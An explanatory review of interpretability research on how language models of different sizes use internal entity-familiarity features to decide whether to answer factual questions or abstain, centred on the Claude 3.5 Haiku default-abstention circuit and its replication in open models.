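# Entity-familiarity features and abstention in small and large language models

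## Familiarity, abstention and model size: the background

Entity-familiarity features are signals inside a language model that mark a named person, film, song or city as one the model can or cannot recall facts about. In the standard illustration, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays. Jordan is a famous basketball player, and Batkin is an invented name.

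A model can answer such a question correctly, guess, or decline. Almost any model can answer correctly about Jordan, so declining would be unhelpful. With Batkin there is nothing to recall, and any sport the model names is a guess, however fluently it is phrased. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Basketball" to the first question. To the second, it apologised that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Some process inside the model makes it respond differently to the two names, and whether the same thing happens in models small enough to run on a personal computer is an open question.

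Abstention means declining to answer because of missing knowledge. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call this knowledge refusal in *Do I Know This Entity?*, and many papers just call it refusal. Abstention is the clearer term because "refusal" also covers different behaviour, such as turning down a request for bomb-making instructions. A hallucination is a fluent, confident answer that is false or made up.

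It is important to count abstentions separately from wrong answers. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and counted 235 correct answers, 147 abstentions and 402 wrong answers. The model also did the grading; a second grader with web search was stricter but agreed substantially. A grader that checked only for the right answer would have counted the abstentions and wrong answers together as 549 failures, treating an honest "I don't know" the same as a confident falsehood.

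Unfamiliar names are also only one source of unanswerable questions. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) distinguishes questions that break a formal rule, such as dividing by zero, from questions that the available evidence does not settle and questions with a false premise. A question about Batkin's sport is hard to classify this way. Strictly, it has a false premise, because Batkin does not exist. But an invented athlete and a real, very obscure one present the same difficulty for the model, since it can recall nothing about either.

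### The residual stream and its features

All the models in this field are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Each layer reads this list and adds to the numbers in it. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final token into a probability for each possible next token. In Qwen3-1.7B, the list is 2,048 numbers long and passes through 28 layers.

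Two kinds of layer do the adding: attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process information within each position. Ferrando and colleagues traced how this works for factual questions in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Early attention layers combine the parts of a name at its last token, so the list at "Jordan" comes to represent Michael Jordan rather than the country or the river. Later attention layers extract the attribute the question asks for and move it to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. The last token of the name is therefore the natural place to look for a signal of familiarity.

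Individual numbers in the stream and individual neurons in the MLP layers seldom have a readable meaning. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers instead look for features. A feature is a direction that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, and a direction is a fixed set of amounts to add, one for each of the 2,048 numbers in the stream. Papers on sparse autoencoders also call a feature a latent.

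A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate small network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites the residual stream at one token as a weighted sum:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

Here x is the residual stream, each d is the direction of one feature, each a is how active that feature is at this token, and b is a constant offset. Ferrando and colleagues write this as SAE(x) = a(x)W_dec + b_dec, where the rows of the matrix W_dec are the directions. To get the activations, their autoencoder multiplies x by a second matrix, adds an offset, and sets every result below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalises both the squared difference between x and its reconstruction and the number of active features. The result is a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any token. For Qwen3-1.7B, the dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) hold about 32,000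 features, with 50 or 100 active at a time depending on the version.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features: "basketball" with direction (1, 0), "first name" with direction (0, 1), and "unfamiliar name" with direction (−0.6, 0.8). If the stream at some token is (3, 1), the autoencoder can represent it as 3 times "basketball" plus 1 times "first name", with "unfamiliar name" at zero. The example deliberately has more features than numbers, so the directions cannot all be independent.

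A familiarity feature is active mainly on entities the model can recall facts about (a known-entity feature) or mainly on those it cannot (an unknown-entity feature). In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a known-entity feature that responds to "Michael Jordan" and to the film "12 Angry Men", and an unknown-entity feature that responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". They count an entity as known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it gets all of them wrong, and they discard everything in between. Whether an entity is known therefore depends on the model. A minor basketball player may be known to a large model and unknown to a small one, so anyone who compares familiarity features across sizes has to decide whether to use the same list of names for every model or make a new list for each.

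*Steering LLMs?* (2026) also cautions that an autoencoder's dictionary may not include every feature of the model. If a search finds no familiarity feature in a small model, the model may lack the signal, or the dictionary may have missed it.

### Steering

Finding a feature that is active on unknown names does not establish that it does anything. To test that, researchers add its direction to the residual stream while the model runs and watch what changes in the reply:

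x_new = x + αd

The new state is the old state plus the feature's direction d multiplied by a chosen strength α. A positive α turns the feature up, and a negative one turns it down. In the toy case, steering along "unfamiliar name" with α = 5 turns (3, 1) into (0, 5). This unintentionally reduces the "basketball" component from 3 to 0 and raises the "first name" component from 1 to 5.

Such side effects are a real worry because the steering strengths are large. Ferrando and colleagues used strengths between 400 and 550 in Gemma 2 2B, about twice the length of the residual stream at the layers concerned. Steering that strongly along any direction might change a model's behaviour, so they also steered with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength for comparison. Even with a good control, steering shows only that a direction can move the model towards declining or answering. Testing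 whether the model relies on that direction without intervention requires other tools.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what is present in the residual stream at one point, but not how one feature causes another. To study that, researchers use a transcoder as a substitute for an MLP layer. The transcoder predicts the layer's output from the layer's input. Like an SAE, it uses only a few active features out of many thousands.

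A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer and writes only to that layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) define it in *Circuit Tracing*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output of layer 10 is therefore the sum of contributions from features at layers 1 to 10. If a model detects "this is Michael Jordan" at layer 6 and strengthens that signal at layers 7 and 8, per-layer transcoders may show a chain of three features, while a cross-layer transcoder can show one. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer* that cross-layer transcoders give sparser circuits but are harder to train.

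A set of transcoders makes it possible to draw an attribution graph, which maps, for a single prompt, which features contributed to which others and finally to the output token. Each link's weight is the activity of the source feature multiplied by a fixed connection strength, and the input to any feature is the sum of the links arriving at it. Suppose an imaginary "decline" feature receives +3 from a feature that is active on every question a user asks, and a "known athlete" feature connects to it with a strength of −0.5. On the Jordan question, the "known athlete" feature is active at 8, so it contributes −4. The total is −1, and the "decline" feature stays inactive. On the Batkin question, the "known athlete" feature is inactive, so the total is +3 and the model declines. This is an example of default abstention, in which the tendency to decline is active unless something suppresses it.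 Lindsey and colleagues describe an arrangement like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Real graphs are far messier. Ameisen and colleagues report that even after they prune a graph to its most influential parts, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and people then group and label the nodes by hand. The transcoders also reproduce the model imperfectly. When the largest cross-layer transcoder for their 18-layer test model replaced the real MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a set of test prompts. Each graph therefore includes "error nodes", which carry whatever the transcoders failed to capture on that prompt and which nobody can interpret. In their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their case studies as successes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing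 circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced tools for using these methods on open models, describes the graphs as partly revealing the steps a model took.

The attribution-graph method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ferrando and colleagues found that unknown-entity features in Gemma 2 work partly by reducing later components' attention to the entity's name, an effect that an attribution graph would largely miss.

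### Base models and chat models

A base model has only been pretrained, which means trained to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. A chat model is the same network after post-training, which is all the further training that teaches it to act as an assistant. According to the model card that NVIDIA reproduces, post-training in the Llama 3.2 family consisted of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's preferences between replies.

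A base model has little reason to decline. In ordinary text, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" come before the name of a sport. They hardly ever come before an admission that the writer has no idea. A model that put much probability on such an admission would predict the text worse, and pretraining would correct it. When Lindsey and colleagues gave that unfinished sentence to Claude 3.5 Haiku without the usual dialogue formatting, the model continued with "Pickleball" and went on to explain the game. (Strictly, this was a chat model running in the manner of a base model.)

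The base version of Gemma 2 2B behaves in much the same way. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a write-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% after Jordan's name. After Batkin's, its top choice was "golf" at 12.1%, with "basketball" at 3.4%. The model spreads probability thinly over many continuations for the unfamiliar name, but the generated text alone doesn't show this, because it names a sport in both cases.

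Models learn to decline questions during post-training, when developers can include examples in which the right reply to an unanswerable question is to say so. Developers differ in how much they do this. Research is complicated by the fact that the available SAEs were often trained on base models, whereas abstention is something chat models do. This is true of the Gemma 2 SAEs that Ferrando and colleagues used and of most of those in *Qwen-Scope*. Ferrando and colleagues found that features from the base model of Gemma 2 still change abstention in the chat model, which they take as a sign that post-training repurposed an existing signal.

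### The models and their sizes

Model size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Model names indicate this number only roughly. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has 1.23 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 3B has 3.21 billion, according to their model card. Ollama, a tool for running models locally, lists Gemma 2 2B as "Gemma 2 2.6B" in its catalogue, so it is about twice the size of Llama 3.2 1B and not much smaller than Llama 3.2 3B. The largest open model in the comparison is Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba Cloud describes as a dense model, meaning that it uses all 27 billion parameters to process every token. It is included because Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, searched it for the familiarity features that Ferrando and colleagues had reported in Gemma 2.

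| Model | Developer | Parameters | Main tools for looking inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | 1.23 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Alibaba | 1.72 billion | SAEs, per-layer transcoders |
| Gemma 2 2B | Google | about 2.6 billion | SAEs, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Meta | 3.21 billion | Linear probes |
| Qwen3-4B | Alibaba | about 4 billion | Per-layer transcoders, linear probes |
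| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | about 8 billion | SAEs |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | about 9 billion | SAEs |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | SAE |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | undisclosed | Cross-layer transcoder |

(A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as whether the model is about to decline, from the residual stream.)

The largest of the open models is about 22 times the size of the smallest, but no single family covers that range. Within one generation of a family, the widest gap is between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, a factor of three or four. Any comparison across a wider gap also changes the developer, the training data and the post-training, and usually the tool.

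Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot be placed on the parameter axis because Anthropic has not disclosed its size. Lindsey and colleagues call it a "lightweight production model", which places it below Anthropic's other models but doesn't show how it compares with a 9-billion or a 27-billion-parameter open model. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page lists it as a closed-weights model released on October 22, 2024, so outsiders cannot count its parameters. Some people estimate the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they can recall, but that would be close to circular here because recall is one of the things under study. It is reasonable to think that Haiku is larger than Gemma 2 2B, and a difference between the two may well have something to do with size, but comparing them cannot show how that difference varies with parameter count.

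### Three questions inside "scale dependence"

People who ask whether the familiarity mechanism depends on scale tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is whether familiarity features exist, meaning internal signals that separate names the model can recall facts about from names it cannot. Researchers can test this in base models as well as chat models. The test requires only a set of known and unknown names and a way to read the residual stream.

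Another question is whether those features suppress a default of declining. This applies only to a model that declines at least some of the time, and it is easy to get wrong because two different arrangements produce the same replies. The tendency to decline may be on by default and turned off by familiarity, or off by default and turned on by unfamiliarity. Either way, the model answers the question about Jordan and declines the one about Batkin. Steering with an unknown-entity feature does not distinguish the two arrangements, since it should increase declining under both. Removing the familiarity signal on the Jordan question is a better test. If declining is the default, the model should begin to decline. Otherwise, it should keep answering until something adds a signal of unfamiliarity.

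The remaining question is whether the resulting abstention is well calibrated, meaning that the model declines the questions it would get wrong and answers the ones it would get right. The abstention rate does not measure this. A model that would get six of ten questions right abstains perfectly if it declines the other four. If it instead declines four of the six it would get right, it gives two right answers and four wrong ones, but its abstention rate is still 40%. A model can also be familiar with a name without knowing the fact in question. In Kazei's test, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, even though the Oscars are well known.

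A model can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names internally and still fail to abstain on the unfamiliar ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on the names of famous and fabricated athletes. At 1.5 billion parameters, a linear probe already separated the two groups with a score of about 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Yet even at 11 billion parameters, the models wrote fluent biographies of the fabricated athletes, and abstention remained negligible. The prompts don't explain this, because Gemma-4-12B, a chat model of about the same size, often abstained under identical ones. It declined in all five of its sampled replies for 24 of 42 fabricated athletes and 28 of 42 real but obscure ones, compared with 7 of 42 famous ones.

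The contrast between famous and fabricated names is easy, and every model in the study did very well on it, so it cannot show whether larger models are better at distinguishing finer degrees of familiarity. It does separate the first question from the other two, because the larger Bielik had the signal but almost never acted on it, while a different model of similar size did. Calibration remains an open question even for that second model, because the 7 famous athletes it declined to discuss count as mistakes only if it would have got their details right.

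## How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku acts on its familiarity signal, and Lindsey and colleagues traced a route by which it does so. Researchers working on open models try to reproduce this account, which rests on attribution graphs for a handful of prompts, drawn with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features, and on experiments that steer groups of those features in the model itself.

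The two main prompts are the questions about Jordan's and Batkin's sports, each with an instruction to answer in one word. For Batkin, the researchers traced back from "I", the first word of the model's apology. For Jordan, they looked at why the features that led to that apology were inactive.

### The circuit

On the Batkin question, two groups of features influence the first word of the reply in opposite directions. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport. A second group, which Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer", pushes against this. In other text, the "can't answer" features are active where the Assistant corrects a user's premise or says that it has too little information. On this question they outweigh the sport features, so the model apologises instead of naming a sport.

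The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active on almost any text formatted as a dialogue between a human and an assistant. In a chat, this input is present whatever the user asks, which is why declining is called the default. A group of "unknown name" features further activates the "can't answer" features. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a generic feature for first names both activate this group, which suggests that the model also treats names as unfamiliar until something in it indicates otherwise.

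The "unknown name" label comes from the group's role in the circuit. In sample text, the same features are active on last names generally, so someone searching a small model by reading sample text might label such a feature "last names" and pass over it.

On the Jordan question, features specific to Michael Jordan activate a broader group of "known entity" and "known answer" features, which respond when a user asks about people or things the model is likely to know. Both the Jordan features and the broader group inhibit "can't answer", and the broader group also inhibits "unknown name". With the tendency to decline suppressed, the model says "Basketball". One path to that answer runs through the Jordan features, and another runs from the word "sport" in the question, which promotes naming a sport in general. Lindsey and colleagues had expected features for a famous person to inhibit the "unknown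 name" group, but had not expected general-purpose familiarity features that work across many entities.

The feature groups in this circuit activate by degrees. Measured as a percentage of each group's higher level on the two prompts, the "known answer" group is at 100% for Jordan, and the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups are at 10% or less. For Batkin, an invented name, the latter two are at 100%, but the "known answer" group, which signals familiarity, is still at 28%.

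The link from the dialogue format to "can't answer" has less support than the rest. For these prompts, Lindsey and colleagues report interventions that steer the other groups, but none that turns off the format features. The "Pickleball" reply gives only indirect support, because that prompt lacked the dialogue format but was also an unfinished sentence, so the reply can't be attributed to the format alone.

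### Steering the circuit

The researchers tested the circuit by holding a whole group of features at a multiple of its normal activity and recording the probabilities for the first word of the reply. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, which limits how much the results could have influenced their interpretation of the circuit.

| Prompt | Intervention | Likeliest openings of the reply |
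|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, apology 9% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" or "can't answer" turned down (two runs) | Chess, at 39% in one run and 88% in the other |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20× | 91% on an opening that leads to "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" or "Underspecified" |
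| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20× | Apology 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20× | Basketball 99% |

The Batkin results are the cleaner of the two sets. Activating familiarity features for the invented name almost eliminated the apology, and the model made up a sport instead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that such interventions make the model claim "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess. Chess was the most likely answer each time, but its probability varied a lot.

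The Jordan results are harder to interpret. If the model declines by default, it should apologise here. With "known answer" at −20×, it stopped saying "Basketball" but did not apologise as it had for Batkin. "Underspecified" and "Hypothetical" could be one-word expressions of uncertainty, but "Playoffs" could not, and looks more like the output of a model that the intervention has disturbed.

A strength of −20× also does much more than remove the familiarity signal, which setting the features to zero would do. It pushes the residual stream hard in the opposite direction, which may have effects that the absence of familiarity alone would not. The experiment fits a default of declining, but a run with the features at zero would test this more directly.

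The activity of the other groups during steering is weaker evidence than the model's replies. The steering technique holds early parts of the computation at precomputed values, so some direct effects of one feature on another will match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the replies.

### Karpathy and Batson

The same circuit may explain a mistake the model makes without steering. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, the model apologised and said it could not confidently name a paper.

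Batson, unlike Batkin, is a real person who has written papers, but the circuit looked much the same. Dialogue features and two apparent "unknown name" features activated "can't answer", and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. When Lindsey and colleagues turned the "known answer" features up to +5×, the model described Batson as a researcher with several papers but still declined to give a title. At +15×, it called Batson an American author and invented a work called "The Batson Principle".

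On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues infer that recognising the name was enough to keep the model from declining, even though it lacked the answer. To test this, they inhibited the familiarity features. When the inhibition was strong enough, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to name a paper. Its reply still credited Karpathy with numerous influential papers and asked which field the user had in mind, so the intervention had not removed the model's information about who he is.

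According to Anthropic's summary, these misfires can happen when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That description does not fit Karpathy well. The model had learned what Karpathy works on, which is presumably why its wrong answer was so plausible. In one of the replies that Lindsey and colleagues print, the model opens with a wrong title, then corrects itself and names a 2015 paper that Karpathy did co-write.

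Any mechanism that relies on familiarity with a name has this weakness, because knowing of a person is much better evidence that the model can answer some questions about them than others. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether Haiku's circuit reflects deeper access to what the model knows or only a guess based on the entity. They conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits.

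### Where the account is incomplete

The last row of the table fits the graph least well. In the graph, "unknown name" features promote "can't answer", so turning them up on the Jordan question should make the model decline. But at +20×, the "can't answer" group stayed at 8% and the model still answered "Basketball". At higher strengths, the model broke down before it began to decline.

Part of the reason may be that the "known answer" features were still fully active and inhibiting "can't answer". But Lindsey and colleagues had expected a different result based on the graph. They attribute the failure to their transcoder, which can learn to reproduce a layer's outputs by a different mechanism from the one the model uses. They add that such failures were uncommon across their case studies.

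To get interesting effects, the researchers had to steer features to activity levels well above any seen on the original prompts, and they conclude that the features and links they identified "capture only a part of the story". If the "known answer" group carried the whole familiarity signal, much weaker steering should have worked. Other features, or parts of the model that the transcoder failed to capture, probably carry some of it.

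A later paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), gives a more specific reason for caution. In a small artificial model whose true circuit was known, a cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step links, and the usual penalties for having many active features can encourage this. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. The Haiku graph's direct link from the dialogue format to "can't answer" might therefore be a shortened version of a longer chain, and a replication with per-layer transcoders could find the intermediate features. That would not undermine the idea that the model declines by default.

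Lindsey and colleagues call their selected successes "existence proofs" and make no claim about how often the mechanism operates. The method is also poorly suited to this subject because its graphs normally include only active features, whereas the "can't answer" features in the Jordan case are inactive. The researchers found the inhibition by comparing two nearly identical prompts, and each new case needs a suitable pair. The transcoder is also less likely to have learned features for obscure entities, so a graph about a real but little-known athlete may consist mostly of error nodes. Anthropic estimates that each circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

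The evidence for the default-abstention account still comes from one model and a few names, so cases from other Claude models would help. Web searches up to December 2026 found no repeat of the analysis on a later or larger Claude model, though one could exist in a system card, the long technical report Anthropic publishes with a model. Some of Anthropic's later circuit work also uses Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, Kauvar's *Circuit Vignette* studies what happens when a prompt tells the model to answer as a preschool student instead of as the usual Assistant.

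Other models may decide whether to answer in a different way. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, measuring how far each attention head and MLP layer pushed the first word of a reply towards answering or abstaining. The push to answer built up in the earlier layers, and the parts that promote abstention acted later, often too weakly to overturn it. That looks like the reverse of Haiku, where the tendency to decline is there from the start and familiarity has to remove it. However, the study used questions that have no definite answer or lack the necessary context, and a model may handle those differently from questions about an unfamiliar name.

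### What a replication must show

The Haiku account makes four claims that a study of another model can test separately.

1. The model has familiarity features. They should separate known from unknown names even when those names played no part in finding them. A feature for Michael Jordan alone is not enough.

2. The model declines by default. Something common to all questions, such as the chat format, should activate the features behind declining, and these should stay active when no familiarity signal arrives. The most direct test is to set the familiarity features to zero on a question the model normally answers. The dictionary also has to contain features for declining. When Lindsey and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, they found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data, and the same gap could hide a "can't answer" feature.

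3. Familiarity inhibits declining. When the familiarity features become more active, the features behind declining should become less active. If the only effect is to make "Basketball" more probable, the answer may simply be outvoting a tendency to decline that nothing has suppressed.

4. Steering works in both directions. More familiarity on an unknown name should produce an invented answer, and less familiarity on a known name should produce a recognisable abstention, not just a damaged reply. Random directions of the same strength should do neither. Lindsey and colleagues describe no such control for the Jordan and Batkin prompts, and with strengths as high as theirs it would be worth having.

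## Four views on what size changes

If one of these tests fails on a model of 1 or 2 billion parameters, the model may be too small to have the mechanism, its developer may never have taught it to decline, or the researcher's dictionary or prompts may have missed a mechanism that is there. If every test succeeds, all models with factual knowledge may develop the mechanism. Each explanation has supporters, but few of them commit to only one. Lindsey and colleagues list as open questions how universal the mechanisms they describe are and how they change with scale.

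### The mechanism is shared

A model that can recall facts about some names will also encounter names it can recall nothing about. On the shared-mechanism view, every such model learns during pretraining to detect whether recall will work, before anyone trains it to decline to answer.

Pretraining rewards a model for distinguishing familiar entities from unfamiliar ones, because this improves its text predictions even if it never declines to answer. Suppose an unfamiliar athlete is equally likely to play any of ten sports. A model's loss on a word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word, so a model that gives each sport 10% has a loss of about 2.3. A model that responds as if it had recalled an answer, giving 73% to one arbitrary sport and 3% to each of the others, has an average loss of about 3.2.

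Unknown-entity features could be useful in a base model because they could prevent mistaken recall. If recall found nothing for an unfamiliar name, the model's probabilities might spread out without a separate signal. But recall probably returns some wrong attributes. "Michael Batkin" shares a first name with many athletes, and the attention heads that extract attributes could pick up a sport that belongs to one of them. A signal of unfamiliarity could prevent this, and Ferrando and colleagues' finding that unknown-entity features reduce attention to the name fits that role.

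Post-training would then only have to connect an existing signal to the words "I don't know". Ferrando and colleagues interpret the effect of base-model features on the chat model this way, and they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning also reused existing mechanisms. They found similar features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though steering had weaker effects there than in Gemma 2 2B. On this view, size mainly changes which names are familiar. A 9-billion-parameter model recognises more basketball players than a 2-billion-parameter one, but it handles unfamiliar names in the same way.

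The claim that this holds for every small model goes beyond Ferrando and colleagues' conclusions. They tested no models below about 2 billion parameters, and they caution that this kind of self-knowledge may be specific to factual recall.

An intermediate possibility is that post-training combines narrow familiarity features into a general one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with harmful requests, where pretraining produces features for many particular kinds of harm and fine-tuning combines them into general "harmful request" features. If familiarity developed the same way, a base model would have separate features for known athletes and known films, but no general one. The base version of Gemma 2 2B does have general features, which is evidence against this possibility, at least for that model.

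### The mechanism develops with capability

Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku's familiarity circuit as a possible basis for a simple form of meta-cognition, meaning knowledge of what one knows. They conjecture that more advanced models may show signs of more sophisticated meta-cognitive circuits. They don't describe these circuits, but the Karpathy mistake suggests that one might respond to whether the model has retrieved a title, not only to whether it recognises the author. They also ask whether the circuits that judge whether the model can answer are separate from those that compute the answer.

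As indirect evidence, they measured how often the same features were active on a paragraph and on its translation. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, especially between English and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. They infer that general representations are linked to capability. A "known entity" feature that works for both athletes and films is also general, so perhaps such features also become more common or more reliable in capable models. This is only an analogy, and it rests on a comparison of two models.

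The behavioural version of the view is older. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know". This is the chance that a randomly sampled answer from the model will be correct. If 12 of 30 sampled answers are right, the true value is 0.4. Larger models predicted this better, and their predictions transferred better to kinds of task that were not in the training data, though calibration on new tasks was often poor.

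Kadavath and colleagues also asked models to judge their own answers. Larger models were better at this too, even though their answers were also improving and the remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot. The researchers took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. If that is right, larger models should have more information for deciding whether to decline.

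These results are hard to apply to chat models for two reasons. Apart from the extra training for P(IK), almost all the models were base models, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that models fine-tuned for a specific purpose would be less well calibrated. Also, a model can estimate accurately whether it knows an answer and still not abstain when the estimate is low.

Some kinds of calibration improve little with size. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares how uncertain base models are while generating text with how well they predict real text, and finds that the mismatch shrinks very slowly as models grow. This mismatch has no direct connection to declining to answer, but the finding is a reason not to assume that larger models are better calibrated in general.

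### Post-training decides

On the post-training view, size determines how much knowledge a model has, and post-training determines what it does when it lacks the answer. Pretraining does little to make a model decline, so that tendency has to come from later training. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, while Llama 3.2 3B declines almost all the questions about recent events that it fails to answer correctly, and concludes that the default "appears to be a post-training property".

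A possible cause, according to Kazei, is the factuality training stage described in Meta's Llama 3 report. Developers find questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly, then generate training examples in which it declines to answer them. If developers repeat this for each model, the examples will depend on what that model knows. A small model would be trained to decline questions about moderately obscure people, and a large one only questions about very obscure people, so good calibration in a small model would be unsurprising.

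The contrast between developers is less clear than this explanation requires. Kazei finds no equivalent stage in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, but Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 report as saying that data encouraging refusals, included to reduce hallucinations, improved the model's factuality scores. Gemma 2 therefore had some training of this kind, and in Kazei's test it abstained at a rate between Qwen's and Llama's. That fits the post-training view reasonably well, but Gemma can't serve as an example of a model that wasn't trained to decline.

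Kazei checked whether size could explain part of the difference. Qwen3-4B, which is larger than Llama 3.2 3B, still resembled Qwen3-1.7B in how much its residual stream revealed about whether an answer would be correct. But this check covered only the correctness signal, not whether the models decline by default. Kazei attributes both to post-training, which is plausible, but a model could have a weak correctness signal and still decline by default. Kazei also acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the training recipe from other differences between model families.

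*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides support from much larger models. It found that size had almost no effect on abstention in Llama 3.1 between 8 and 405 billion parameters, whereas successive stages of post-training on the same base model raised or lowered abstention. However, most of its questions are unanswerable for reasons other than an unfamiliar name, such as missing context or a false premise. A model could therefore improve with size at recognising obscure athletes without improving on these questions.

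### The tools differ

The remaining view is that an apparent difference between a small model and a large one could come from the choice of models, dictionaries, prompts, controls or steering strengths, all of which vary between studies.

The best evidence that dictionaries matter this much comes from Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, which are the simplest to compare because their meaning is clear. With some families of SAE, deleting such a feature did lasting damage to the model's prediction of the word, but with another family the same base model recovered almost at once. Differences between SAE families were larger than the effects of model size within a family. Familiarity features are more complex than single-word features, and Cho and colleagues argue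 that more complex features are probably at least as unstable, though they present this as a plausible extension they haven't demonstrated.

The weaker steering effects that Ferrando and colleagues saw in larger models may partly reflect the SAE dictionaries rather than the models. They used Gemma Scope for both Gemma models and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B, so the Llama result confounds the model with the dictionary. The Gemma 2 9B result avoids this confound, but dictionary size could still matter. The Gemma Scope dictionaries that Cho and colleagues analysed have 16,384 features per layer for both the 2B and the 9B model. A dictionary of fixed size may describe a larger model less completely, and steering with a less complete feature could make the mechanism look weaker.

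Steering methods are not comparable either. Ferrando and colleagues steer at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question, whereas Kazei steers once, at the last token of the prompt. Measures of success also differ. Ferrando and colleagues search replies for stock phrases, while Lindsey and colleagues look at the first word. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B strongly, every reply began like an abstention, but only about a third were abstentions.

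Hanna and colleagues note that the tools for finding circuits are complex and scattered over several libraries, which makes it harder to keep the method constant. Researchers may be able to do without the dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they trace circuits directly in the neurons. Every model has neurons, so researchers could apply the same procedure at each size without training a dictionary or worrying about whether one model's dictionary was better than another's.

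### Predictions and tests

The views make different predictions about four models that researchers could actually compare.

| View | Base model of 1–2 billion parameters | Its chat version | Larger model, same family | Same-size model, another family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | General familiarity features | The same features influence declining | Same arrangement, more familiar names | Same arrangement, somewhat different names |
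| Capability | Weak features, or separate ones for each type of entity | Crude abstention, with many Karpathy-type mistakes | More general features, more sensitive to the particular fact | Similar to the first model if equally capable |
| Post-training | Perhaps familiarity features, but no default of declining | Declines by default only if training taught it to | Same default if the recipe is the same | Different default if the recipe differs |
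| Tools | Result varies with the dictionary | Result varies with prompt, strength and grading | Difference shrinks when methods match | Difference shrinks when methods match |

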